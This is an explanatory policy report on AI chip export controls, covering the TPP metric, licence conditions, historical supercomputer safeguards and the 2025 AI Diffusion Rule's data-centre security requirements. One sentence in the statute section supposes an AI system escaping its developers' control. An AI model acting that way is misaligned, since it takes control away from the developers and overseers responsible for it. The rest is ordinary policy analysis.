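# Conditions on the export and import of AI chips as a way to enforce AI safety standards

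## How a trade rule can carry a safety standard

Export controls are a government's rules on which goods may leave the country, where they may go and who may receive them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to certain countries, and the government may attach licence conditions, which are duties that the exporter or the buyer accepts in return for permission to ship.

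US officials have mostly used conditions on AI chip exports to keep computing power away from China's armed forces. In principle, similar conditions could spread AI security and safety standards. A government might allow chip exports only to data centres that protect their contents from theft, or only to companies that test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. An importing country could also set its own conditions on the chips it lets in. However, these conditions would have little force if buyers could get equivalent chips elsewhere without them.

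### The chip and its measure

Only a few firms design AI chips, and fewer still can manufacture them, because a newcomer would have to find a way round the existing suppliers of manufacturing, machinery and design software. People who write about export controls often count computing power in Nvidia H100s. Each H100 holds 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, according to NVIDIA (2022). Nvidia designed the chip, but TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it. The most advanced factories need machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. The software for laying out such chips comes mostly from American firms, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) notes.

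*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can withhold chips. Computing power can also be measured, so a regulator can write a specific amount into a rule.

The quantity in the US rules is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, defined it in its rule of October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

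TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is included because manufacturers' data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Including it makes results at different bit lengths more comparable, since a chip can often do twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. If the results still differ, the highest result counts.

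The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. BIS counts only dense calculations, and Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, lists the chip's dense speed at 8 bits as 1,978.9 trillion operations per second, which is then multiplied by 8. The 16-bit figure, 989.4, gives the same result when multiplied by 16. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which would yield 31,664, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the chip's speed by exploiting regular patterns of zeros in the data.

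The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its main threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, and an H100 has more than three times that. BIS also divides TPP by the area of the silicon, and a chip with a TPP of only 1,600 can be controlled if the result is high enough. Under the Export Administration Regulations, licence applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment, which comes to about 15.8 million for a thousand H100s.

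TPP leaves out memory, among other things. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the earlier H100 but more and faster memory. BIS therefore set a limit on memory speed as well as a TPP limit of 21,000 when it eased the rules for some sales to China in January 2026. More importantly for safety standards, TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, not how its owner uses it. A regulator can use TPP to decide which sales need a licence, but it has to apply the safety standard through the licence's conditions.

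### How an export licence works

The Export Administration Regulations, or EAR, put four questions in front of an exporter.

- **Item.** AI chips fall under an entry numbered 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.
- **Destination.** In the 2023 text, exporters needed a licence to send such computers to countries that the EAR groups together over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, apart from some close partners. The strictest treatment goes to the restricted countries: Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
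- **End user.** BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive goods under the EAR without a licence.
- **End use.** Work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence can bring in a licence requirement for goods that would otherwise travel freely.

An exporter that misclassifies an item or ships to a listed organisation breaks the rules whether or not it knew. The end-use controls depend on what the exporter knew, but US regulators interpret "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability that something is wrong, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide. In July 2025 one exporter agreed to a corporate penalty of $140 million on that basis. Exporters therefore have a reason to investigate their customers even where no licence condition requires it. BIS expects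 them to follow up on warning signs, such as a buyer who will not give an installation address or whose data centre lacks the power supply to run the chips.

The EAR contain licence exceptions, which allow shipments that meet set criteria to go ahead without individual licences. One exception, NAC, can cover chips that reach a TPP of 4,800 but are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as powerful gaming graphics cards. BIS can also approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user (VEU), who then receives controlled goods without a new licence each time. This status saves months of waiting, and a government can ask for something in return.

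US export controls would miss much of the chip trade if they covered only goods made in America, since a Taiwanese company manufactures the H100. BIS therefore uses its foreign direct product rules to claim authority over goods made abroad with US technology, even if they never enter the United States. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules. A foreign company that ignores them risks being placed on the Entity List, which would cut it off from American suppliers. Völkerrechtsblog argues that the main companies in the supply chain comply because of this risk, not out of a sense of legal duty.

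One company commented to BIS that the rules' long reach would lead foreign manufacturers to design American content out of their products. BIS refused to narrow the rules but said it would watch for signs of this. Another commenter pointed out that Chinese customers could get around the rules by renting computing power in other countries, without ever receiving a chip. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still working out how to respond.

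For each kind of sale that requires a licence, BIS publishes a review policy explaining how it will judge applications. A government that wants to use conditions has to have officials decide case by case, because exporters can't gain a licence by meeting conditions under a policy of denial, and they have no reason to meet them if no licence is required. The January 2026 rule made this change for some chips bound for China, replacing denial with case-by-case review and listing what applicants had to show.

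### What the statute allows

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act explicitly lets the Secretary of Commerce impose conditions on "United States persons and foreign persons", and suspend or revoke licences (50 U.S.C. § 4813). A condition can therefore bind a data-centre company in Abu Dhabi as well as the American firm that sells to it.

The law's purposes are narrower than the powers it grants. Congress allowed controls to keep goods out of weapons programmes, terrorism, hostile military projects and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also named the preservation of US military superiority, the strength of the defence industry, international obligations, and American foreign policy, in which it expressly included human rights and support for democracy. AI safety is not on the list, but some safety conditions would still fit fairly easily. A duty to test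 whether a model helps people build biological weapons is close to the clause on weapons of mass destruction, and a test for skill at hacking power grids is close to the one on infrastructure. A duty to guard against an AI system escaping its developers' control would probably have to rest on foreign policy, the broadest purpose and the easiest for a new administration to redefine.

BIS justified the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, its most ambitious attempt to control AI chips worldwide, by "national security and foreign policy interests". It used nearly the same words a year later for a rule that made sales to China easier. Anyone who drafts a safety condition would have to justify it in the same terms. The statute also permits controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy and only to the extent necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export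 Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes balancing security and export competitiveness as a difficulty that Congress and the executive have faced for decades.

### Permits on the buyer's side

The receiving country has its own controls, including import permits. An import permit is permission that a government gives, or a declaration that it requires, before goods may enter. Some permits are a formality for collecting statistics, and officials issue them to anyone who applies. Officials can refuse to issue others, and these can carry conditions just as an export licence can. For example, the importer might have to register where the chips will be installed or show that the data centre meets a national security standard.

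The import certificate is an older document that served the exporting country. Western governments used it during the Cold War to stop sensitive goods from reaching the Soviet bloc through a third country. The buyer described the goods to its own government and promised to import them and not to re-export them without permission. The government certified the promise, and the buyer forwarded the certificate to the seller, who attached it to the export licence application. After delivery, the buyer's government could issue a second document confirming that the goods had arrived. The exporting state could therefore rely on a government with its own customs officers and courts, rather than on the word of a distant company. That government had vouched for the end use and would have to answer for it if the goods disappeared.

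Private companies now carry much of that burden. Exporters collect signed end-use statements from their customers, but Morgan Lewis warns data centres not to rely on them, because a signature does not outweigh other signs of a violation. Customers in China may also be legally unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. A certificate from the buyer's government avoids some of these problems if that government is willing to issue one and the exporting state has reason to believe it.

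### Diversion, security and safety conditions

Conditions on AI chips differ in what they protect against, and the differences decide who is able to check them.

A diversion condition concerns who may receive or use the chips. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, a Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers (BIS, 2026). Banks have long had to do this kind of know-your-customer (KYC) check, finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. An inspector can test compliance by reading customer files and counting chips.

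Security conditions are meant to protect the chips, the building and the model weights from theft and intrusion. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The licences that the US government announced for certain Middle Eastern countries were to carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted by Morgan Lewis. To check such a condition, someone has to enter the data centre, examine its locks and networks, and preferably try to break in.

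A safety condition applies to the AI itself. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was then running the start-up Inflection, proposed that the United States sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards for AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites the idea as an example of the leverage that chips could give. Suleyman's idea remained a proposal. Other requirements can be mistaken for safety conditions. The January 2026 rule, for example, requires independent testing in the United States to verify "performance and security", but the laboratory tests the chip, and no one examines the models that the buyer will train on it.

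Safety conditions also have to reach further than the other conditions, because the company that buys the chips is often a cloud provider that rents them to the company training the model. The provider can secure its own facilities, but it cannot test a customer's model unless the rental contract allows it. The licence condition therefore has to be repeated in that contract, to which the licensing government is not a party.

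A further problem for all of them is that the seller can neither recall chips nor control their use once they have left the country, as Egan and Heim point out. A provider that rents out computing power, by contrast, can cut off a customer at any moment and already knows from its billing records how much each customer uses. When a buyer owns its chips, the government's leverage comes largely from controlling the next shipment. That leverage can still be strong if the company plans to expand every year, but weak if it has bought all the chips it needs.

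### The demand signal

A condition directly affects only the buyer who signs it. Its larger effect might be to change the market for everyone by creating a demand signal. A demand signal gives suppliers enough evidence that buyers will need a product or standard to justify investing in it.

Suppose a government announces that, from a certain date, it will license AI chips only to data centres with a specified level of security. Operators who want the chips then need secure equipment and proof that a licensing officer will accept. Auditors train staff to meet the new demand. Equipment makers that could not justify designing a secure server cabinet for two or three worried customers can justify it for fifty who must have one. Once the design exists, each further unit is cheap, and auditors get faster with practice. Eventually, the secure version may cost so little extra that operators not covered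 by the rule buy it too, perhaps because an insurer gives a discount or a client asks for it.

The following figures are invented to illustrate how operators decide whether to upgrade their security. A large operator wants 10,000 controlled chips. Over four years, each would earn it $6,000 more than the best chip it could buy without a licence, so the licence is worth $60 million to it. The required security upgrade costs $25 million to build and $5 million a year to run, or $45 million in total, so the operator complies and is $15 million better off. A small operator that wants 2,000 chips would gain $12 million from a licence, but its upgrade would cost $25 million because much of the expense is fixed, so it gives up on the chips. A domestic operator needs no licence, but the upgrade would bring it $20 million through cheaper insurance and new clients. Because the upgrade would cost it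 $45 million, it doesn't upgrade either. If these costs fell by 60 per cent as suppliers gained experience, the upgrade would cost the small operator $10 million and the domestic operator $18 million, and both would be better off upgrading.

| Operator (invented figures) | Gain from upgrading | Cost at first | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, needs a licence | $60 million | $45 million | $18 million |
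| Small, needs a licence | $12 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| Domestic, needs no licence | $20 million | $45 million | $18 million |

At the later prices, all the operators upgrade, including the one that no rule required to. This depends on the large operators upgrading first, at the early price, and they are easily deterred.

They are put off partly by doubt about whether the rule will last. If the government drops the condition, everyone gets the chips and the upgrade brings no advantage. The large operator should therefore multiply its $60 million by the chance that the rule survives. If that chance is below 75 per cent, the result is less than $45 million and the operator does better to wait. Suppliers make a similar calculation about the operators, so doubt about the rule affects both decisions. An equipment maker will not retool a factory for a rule when published accounts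 disagree on whether it exists, as they do about the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the US government said that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. In February 2026 Morgan Lewis found it still "on the books" and advised companies not to base long-term plans on non-enforcement. Völkerrechtsblog, however, describes the rule as formally rescinded in 2025. That seems to be mistaken, since a copy of the Export Administration Regulations checked in August 2026 still tells applicants what to do about per-country TPP allocations, which fits the caps that the rule introduced.

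Vague wording also discourages compliance. "Rigorous security" could mean the $45 million upgrade or one that costs $90 million. An operator that thinks both equally likely expects to pay $67.5 million for a gain of $60 million, and declines. Nor can an auditor certify compliance with such a vague phrase. A workable rule needs much more precision. To define TPP, for example, BIS had to settle even whether multiplications by zero count. Nobody has yet defined "safe AI" that precisely, so safety conditions are harder to audit than security conditions, for which auditors can at least borrow from established practice in other industries.

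The signal also weakens if another seller offers chips without conditions, even if those chips are worse. If a rival's chips would earn the large operator $40 million of the $60 million, only $20 million still depends on the licence, and the upgrade is no longer worth its cost. Congress recognized the general problem. In the U.S. Code title, it stated that one country's controls on goods "widely available from foreign sources" are less effective, and it ordered the Commerce Department to set up a process for judging whether foreign goods are comparable in quality and plentiful enough to defeat a control. How close the Chinese chipmakers are to that point is disputed. A strict condition also helps them a little, because the buyers it drives away become their customers.

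Last, someone has to check that operators comply. Without inspections, an operator that signs the condition and skips the upgrade keeps the whole $60 million, while an honest one keeps $15 million. If the only penalty is losing the $60 million, inspectors would have to catch more than three cheats in four to make compliance more profitable. An additional fine of $90 million would lower that to three in ten. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for infrequent inspection, but not for a complete lack of it, and existing controls are weak on inspection. Ansari observes that export controls rely on end use being verifiable after the sale but provide no means of verifying it. One company complained to BIS that a Chinese computer centre could sign an end-use statement while below the supercomputer threshold, then quietly add processors. BIS answered that it encourages such statements but does not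 expect exporters to collect them from every computer user in China, and that exporters should rely on the information they receive in the normal course of business.

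## Safeguards on supercomputer exports, 1980s to 2000s

Long before it controlled AI chips, the United States required some buyers of supercomputers to guard the machines, record who used them and let inspectors examine the programs run on them, as well as sign an end-use statement. American officials feared that a computer sold for weather forecasting would help its owner design nuclear weapons.

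Japan was the only serious producer besides the United States, according to *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers* by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned for strict controls. From 1984 the two governments coordinated their controls through an arrangement known as the "Supercomputer Regime", according to *Export Controls* (1998) by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). Without coordination, a buyer who disliked the American conditions could have bought from Japan. In 1991 the two governments agreed on strict safeguards for countries that posed a security or proliferation concern. They would consult each other before each export to such a country, according to a White House statement. A supercomputer then meant any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (195 MTOPS), according to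 the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. Like TPP, MTOPS measured a theoretical maximum.

### What a safeguards plan required

The buyer signed a document that set out its duties, and the US government made those duties a condition of the licence. BIS later published a standard version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, which dates from after a rule change in 2006. Under it, the buyer promised the following:

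- It would use the computer only for approved activities, and never for nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons.
- It would keep the machine in a secure building, with round-the-clock monitoring of computer security.
- Its security staff would vet every user, issue the passwords and change them at unpredictable intervals.
- They would inspect programs where necessary, delete any that broke the licence, and keep usage logs for at least two years.
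- Nobody would run programs on the computer over a network without BIS's permission.
- The buyer would not move the machine, upgrade it or combine it with others without permission.
- US officials could inspect the site at short notice, analyse any program and check the logs.

GAO described many of the same measures in 1998, along with remote electronic monitoring, so the main elements are older than this form. According to its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a plan for every licence to export to countries it considered risky. In most commercial cases the buyer's signature was enough, but sometimes the importing government also had to certify the plan, much as it would an import certificate.

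These safeguards were diversion conditions, backed by security conditions. The locks and passwords were meant to keep weapons designers away from the machine. Program inspections came closer to a safety condition because they covered what the buyer computed, but inspectors looked only for forbidden work, and no one had to show that a permitted program was safe.

### The Cray sales to India

India wanted a supercomputer to predict the monsoon. It would produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on a less powerful machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Pentagon officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. The United States asked that Americans operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India refused on grounds of sovereignty.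 Negotiators reached a tentative agreement in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. The terms were secret, but observers widely believed that Washington had dropped both demands.

India also wanted at least two machines of the latest models, but it got one smaller machine. In November 1987 a minister told parliament that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the higher-capacity X-MP/24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). He added that the two used identical processors and that the smaller model met India's needs. A month earlier, however, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi had written to President Reagan accepting the model on offer but hoping for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements" (National Security Archive, 1987).

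The restrictions on the Cray supercomputer delivered to New Delhi's weather centre seem to have been enforced. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine remained under direct US security until 1994. In 1992 the *Times of India* complained that aeronautical engineers had tried to use it for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles, and had been turned away. Stuart Auerbach retold the episode in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) on a website about Cray's history. The manufacturer cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. It is good evidence that they can work for a single machine with American security around it, but few buyers would accept that arrangement.

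A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million computer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but US officials spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use in weapons work. India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old, and Cray could find no other buyer.

Meanwhile India had spent $10 million on its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, easily obtained computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though far behind the best Crays. It cost $350,000, and 14 customers had bought one, including two research institutes in Russia. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. A Cray executive said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers.

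Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, concluded the opposite, that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to buy. The later evidence partly supports him. In 1998 US energy officials, whom India had not allowed to test a Param computer, believed that the machines reached about 2,000 MTOPS, a level at which many exports no longer needed a licence. GAO judged that Indian, Chinese and Russian machines still lagged well behind in quantity, quality and power. Through the safeguards dispute, the United States lost a customer and could no longer see what that customer was computing, but India did not gain a machine equal to the best American ones.

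### Tiers and rising thresholds

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports, an approach that the AI Diffusion Rule revived in 2025. Buyers in tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Buyers in tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe, needed a licence only for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could receive computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya, were practically forbidden.

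Most of the conditions disappeared along with the licences. Officials approved 395 licences for such computers in fiscal 1995 but only 42 in fiscal 1997. Exporters now had to decide whether a customer was civilian, and in China they often could not tell. Because so few buyers had to sign safeguards plans, the plans could hardly create a demand signal.

The administration then kept raising the thresholds. The figures below come from three GAO reports and from *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

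| Date | Licence-free limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |

The limit rose twelvefold in five years. Officials reviewed it every six months at the industry's urging and based it on what manufacturers expected to sell. In August 2000, for example, officials chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year. The administration justified a later increase by predicting that 32-processor machines would become common, but GAO found that this "has not materialized", as IT World Canada reported.

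Military usefulness had less influence on the thresholds. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report to Congress on the August 2000 increase mentioned 22 of them and did not assess how any of the 22 would affect US security if another country had it.

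### What the inspectors could see

The 1996 rules soon led to a scandal when American companies shipped computers to China and Russia without licences, including 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million, the maximum fine. In response, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998 to require exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If an agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The department also had to check every such computer after delivery, even if the sale had not needed a licence.

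Advance notice worked fairly well as a filter. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notifications in about 13 months. Agencies objected to 101, mostly because the buyer might have military or weapons connections. Of the resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which also blocked those exports unless the seller reapplied. All 16 approved licences required a safeguards plan. Some exporters avoided the process by selling computers rated just below 2,000 MTOPS instead.

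The checks after delivery went worse. In the first year, the Commerce Department completed 104 checks for 390 exported computers. China had received 191 of those computers, and American inspectors had seen only one of them. China allowed no visits before June 1998. After that, it allowed visits only to computers for which it had issued an end-user certificate, which US rules did not yet require exporters to obtain. US allies Britain, France and Germany also barred American inspectors, but they did the checks themselves and sent the results to the US government.

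Commerce rated all 104 completed checks as favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its permitted use. The visits could catch a physical diversion, and evidence that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user was found during one unfinished check. The visits could not establish what a computer had been calculating. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal the computer's use. An expert could determine it from the computer's internal data, but the work would be costly and intrusive.

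The safeguards plans gave the government a right to that data, but Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed usage logs, though they might have in the past. They also said they made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the exporter ultimately responsible for monitoring its own customer.

GAO's later audit, *Export Controls* (2004), covered all goods with both civilian and military uses, not just computers. Between 2000 and 2002, Commerce attached conditions to 99 per cent of its licences for countries of concern but checked only 6 per cent of those licences. Auditors spoke to 25 foreign companies that had been checked. Only 5 had a copy of their conditions, and 9 said the American officials had never raised them. In 62 cases, agents had reported a favourable result without seeing the goods. About two-thirds of the agents who answered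 a survey found compliance easy to assess for computers, which is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' warning unless the agents had simpler conditions than end use in mind.

### Why clustering broke the system

The rules applied to individual computers, but a buyer could link many ordinary machines into a cluster and divide a problem among them. By 1999 people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, more than twice the tier 3 limit set the following year. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, so in theory seven to ten of them matched that limit. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

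Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without the manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. But the necessary skills existed in China and India. A facility in India that the US government had listed as a proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

Foreign competition had much less to do with the system's decline. GAO found in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US makers without restrictions. US components defeated the controls. India built the Param with American microprocessors, and China also based its machines on US technology.

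*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that a new desktop computer typically reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004. Many therefore exceeded the original civilian limit for China. The House of Representatives had nevertheless voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing the requirements of the 1998 act. In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure and deleted the EAR section on high-performance computers (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The requirement for safeguards plans remained in an annex on licence applications.

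### How far the precedent carries over to AI chips

AI chips are already made for clusters, and US rules control the chip itself, which closes the gap India used to get around the supercomputer rules. A buyer who wants to avoid a licence has to combine many more, weaker chips. Matching the combined TPP of a thousand H100s would take about 3,300 chips just below the 4,800 threshold, or about 9,900 chips just below 1,600, where the rule on computing power per area can begin to apply. The weak point is the licence exception for powerful gaming cards, the nearest modern equivalent of the desktop parts that made the supercomputer rules ineffective.

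Networking also favours the regulator more than it did in the 1990s. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange intermediate results, and they stand idle if the links are slow. A cluster of 9,900 weak chips would therefore probably do less useful work than its TPP suggests, while needing more cabling and electricity. A substitute for a thousand H100s would probably be expensive, whereas the Param was cheap compared with a Cray. The regulator's advantage would shrink if researchers found ways to train large models over slower connections.

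In 2000 anyone could buy a suitable processor from a mass-market supplier, whereas only a few firms make competitive AI chips. A country that refuses American conditions would therefore find it much harder to repeat what India did with $10 million, though a large country willing to spend far more might still try.

The Commerce Department struggled to visit 390 computers in a year, and a single order of AI chips can contain more than 390 chips. But those chips may all go to the same building, where an inspector can count them in one visit if the host government allows it.

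As chips improve, a fixed TPP threshold will cover more and more ordinary products, as fixed MTOPS thresholds did, and manufacturers will again press for a higher one. TPP also shares MTOPS's main technical fault of ignoring memory speed and the connections between processors.

Counting chips also does not show what they compute. To enforce an AI safety condition, an inspector would have to learn which model the buyer trained and whether anyone tested it, which is harder than spotting a missile calculation on a weather computer. Laboratory officials doubted that Commerce Department inspectors could spot even the missile calculation, partly because the inspectors had received no training in computers.

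## The AI Diffusion Rule: more chips for data centres that meet security standards

The supercomputer safeguards applied to one buyer and one machine at a time. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried a similar exchange worldwide. Under its AI Diffusion Rule, a company in most countries could buy several times as many AI chips if its data centres met a published list of security standards.

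Most of the rule was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the new administration told enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said it would formally withdraw it in a later notice, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The evidence is therefore limited to the rule's text, the arguments over it and any preparations companies made in the four months after it was issued.

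### A licence for every destination

Before 2025, exporters could send AI chips to many countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, required a licence for every destination. The bureau reasoned that chips and models could be diverted from any country, even from an approved company in an allied one. It cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no control applied. Officials would judge applications by the destination, the amount of computing power and the security requirements the recipient had accepted.

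The rule then exempted a large part of the trade. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the operative text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists 18 exempt allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A buyer qualified only if its data centre and headquarters were both in these places or the United States, so a Gulf company's data centre in Germany was not exempt.

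Sales to the 18 countries were almost unrestricted, but buyers there had to sign a certificate once, promising among other things not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the public that no restrictions applied to these sales.

The restricted countries could still expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were in a middle tier. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, technology security and clean energy. AGORA's copy lists no country that had signed one.

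Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. Any recipient outside the restricted countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, after signing a short statement. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not exceed it by ordering through subsidiaries. Exporters also had to notify BIS before any shipment of roughly 200 H100s or more. According to the White House, the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify.

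| Buyer | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One recipient using the small-order exception | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a middle-tier country | 790 million, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, if their government signed an arrangement | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One national validated end user, per country | 5,064 million by early 2027 | 320,000 |
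| One universal validated end user, per middle-tier country | 7 per cent of what it owned worldwide | no fixed number |

The rule also controlled the weights of advanced AI models for the first time. Exporters needed a licence to send a model's weights abroad if its developer kept them private and training had taken at least 10^26 operations. This threshold helps to explain the chip limits. If an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak during training, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 1,700 chips would need almost five years to reach the threshold, but 50,000 would need only two months. The small-order exception therefore kept its users far from the most advanced models, although the country cap by itself did not.

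### The two validated end-user routes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had opened its validated end-user programme to data centres a few months earlier (*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 30 September 2024). Applicants described their guards, networks, staff checks and suppliers, and named their present and likely customers. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each application together. The applicant's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would stay in "safe and secure use", and the applicant had to let American inspectors in. BIS then set conditions case by case, so companies did not know in advance exactly what they would have to build.

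The Diffusion Rule replaced much of that discretion with one published list, and split the programme in two.

Companies with headquarters in the United States or the 18 exempt places could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the restricted countries with a single approval. BIS aimed to decide within 30 days and gave up the right to add requirements at that stage. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 exempt places, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to place them all.

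National status was open to companies from anywhere except the restricted countries. It covered one country at a time, and BIS could add requirements where it saw more risk. A middle-tier company also needed its government to have an arrangement with the United States. If either government cancelled the arrangement, the company could lose its status through no fault of its own.

### What a data centre had to do

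The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the conditions for both routes in 19 numbered paragraphs. The main security conditions were these:

- The data centre had to meet a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline the US government uses to certify cloud services for its unclassified data. It also had to apply nine further controls from NIST 800-53, the federal catalogue of security measures. Under one of the nine, testers try to get past the building's physical defences.
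- Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Server areas could have no windows.
- The operator needed hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering, as well as procedures to stop anyone from seizing the chips.
- Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting. People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a restricted country were ineligible, and former employees of companies from those countries needed extra checks. The operator also had to run a programme to detect disloyal insiders.
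- The operator had to agree a plan with the chip supplier for securing shipments, and tell BIS within 30 days of any theft, loss or tampering. It also had to dispose of old chips in a way that others could verify.
- The weights of the most advanced closed models had to stay on machines that held no other organisation's data.

The rule set unusually exact limits on how fast data could leave those machines. Operators had to review every interface through which someone might reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and limit its output rate to what its legitimate purpose required. If that rate would still let an attacker extract the whole model within six months, the interface could offer only narrow, well-defined functions. For example, a model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up a terabyte. Copying it in six months requires sending about 63,000 bytes a second, or about 10,000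 English words. A popular chatbot can easily produce more than that, so its operator would have had to restrict users to functions such as sending prompts and reading answers.

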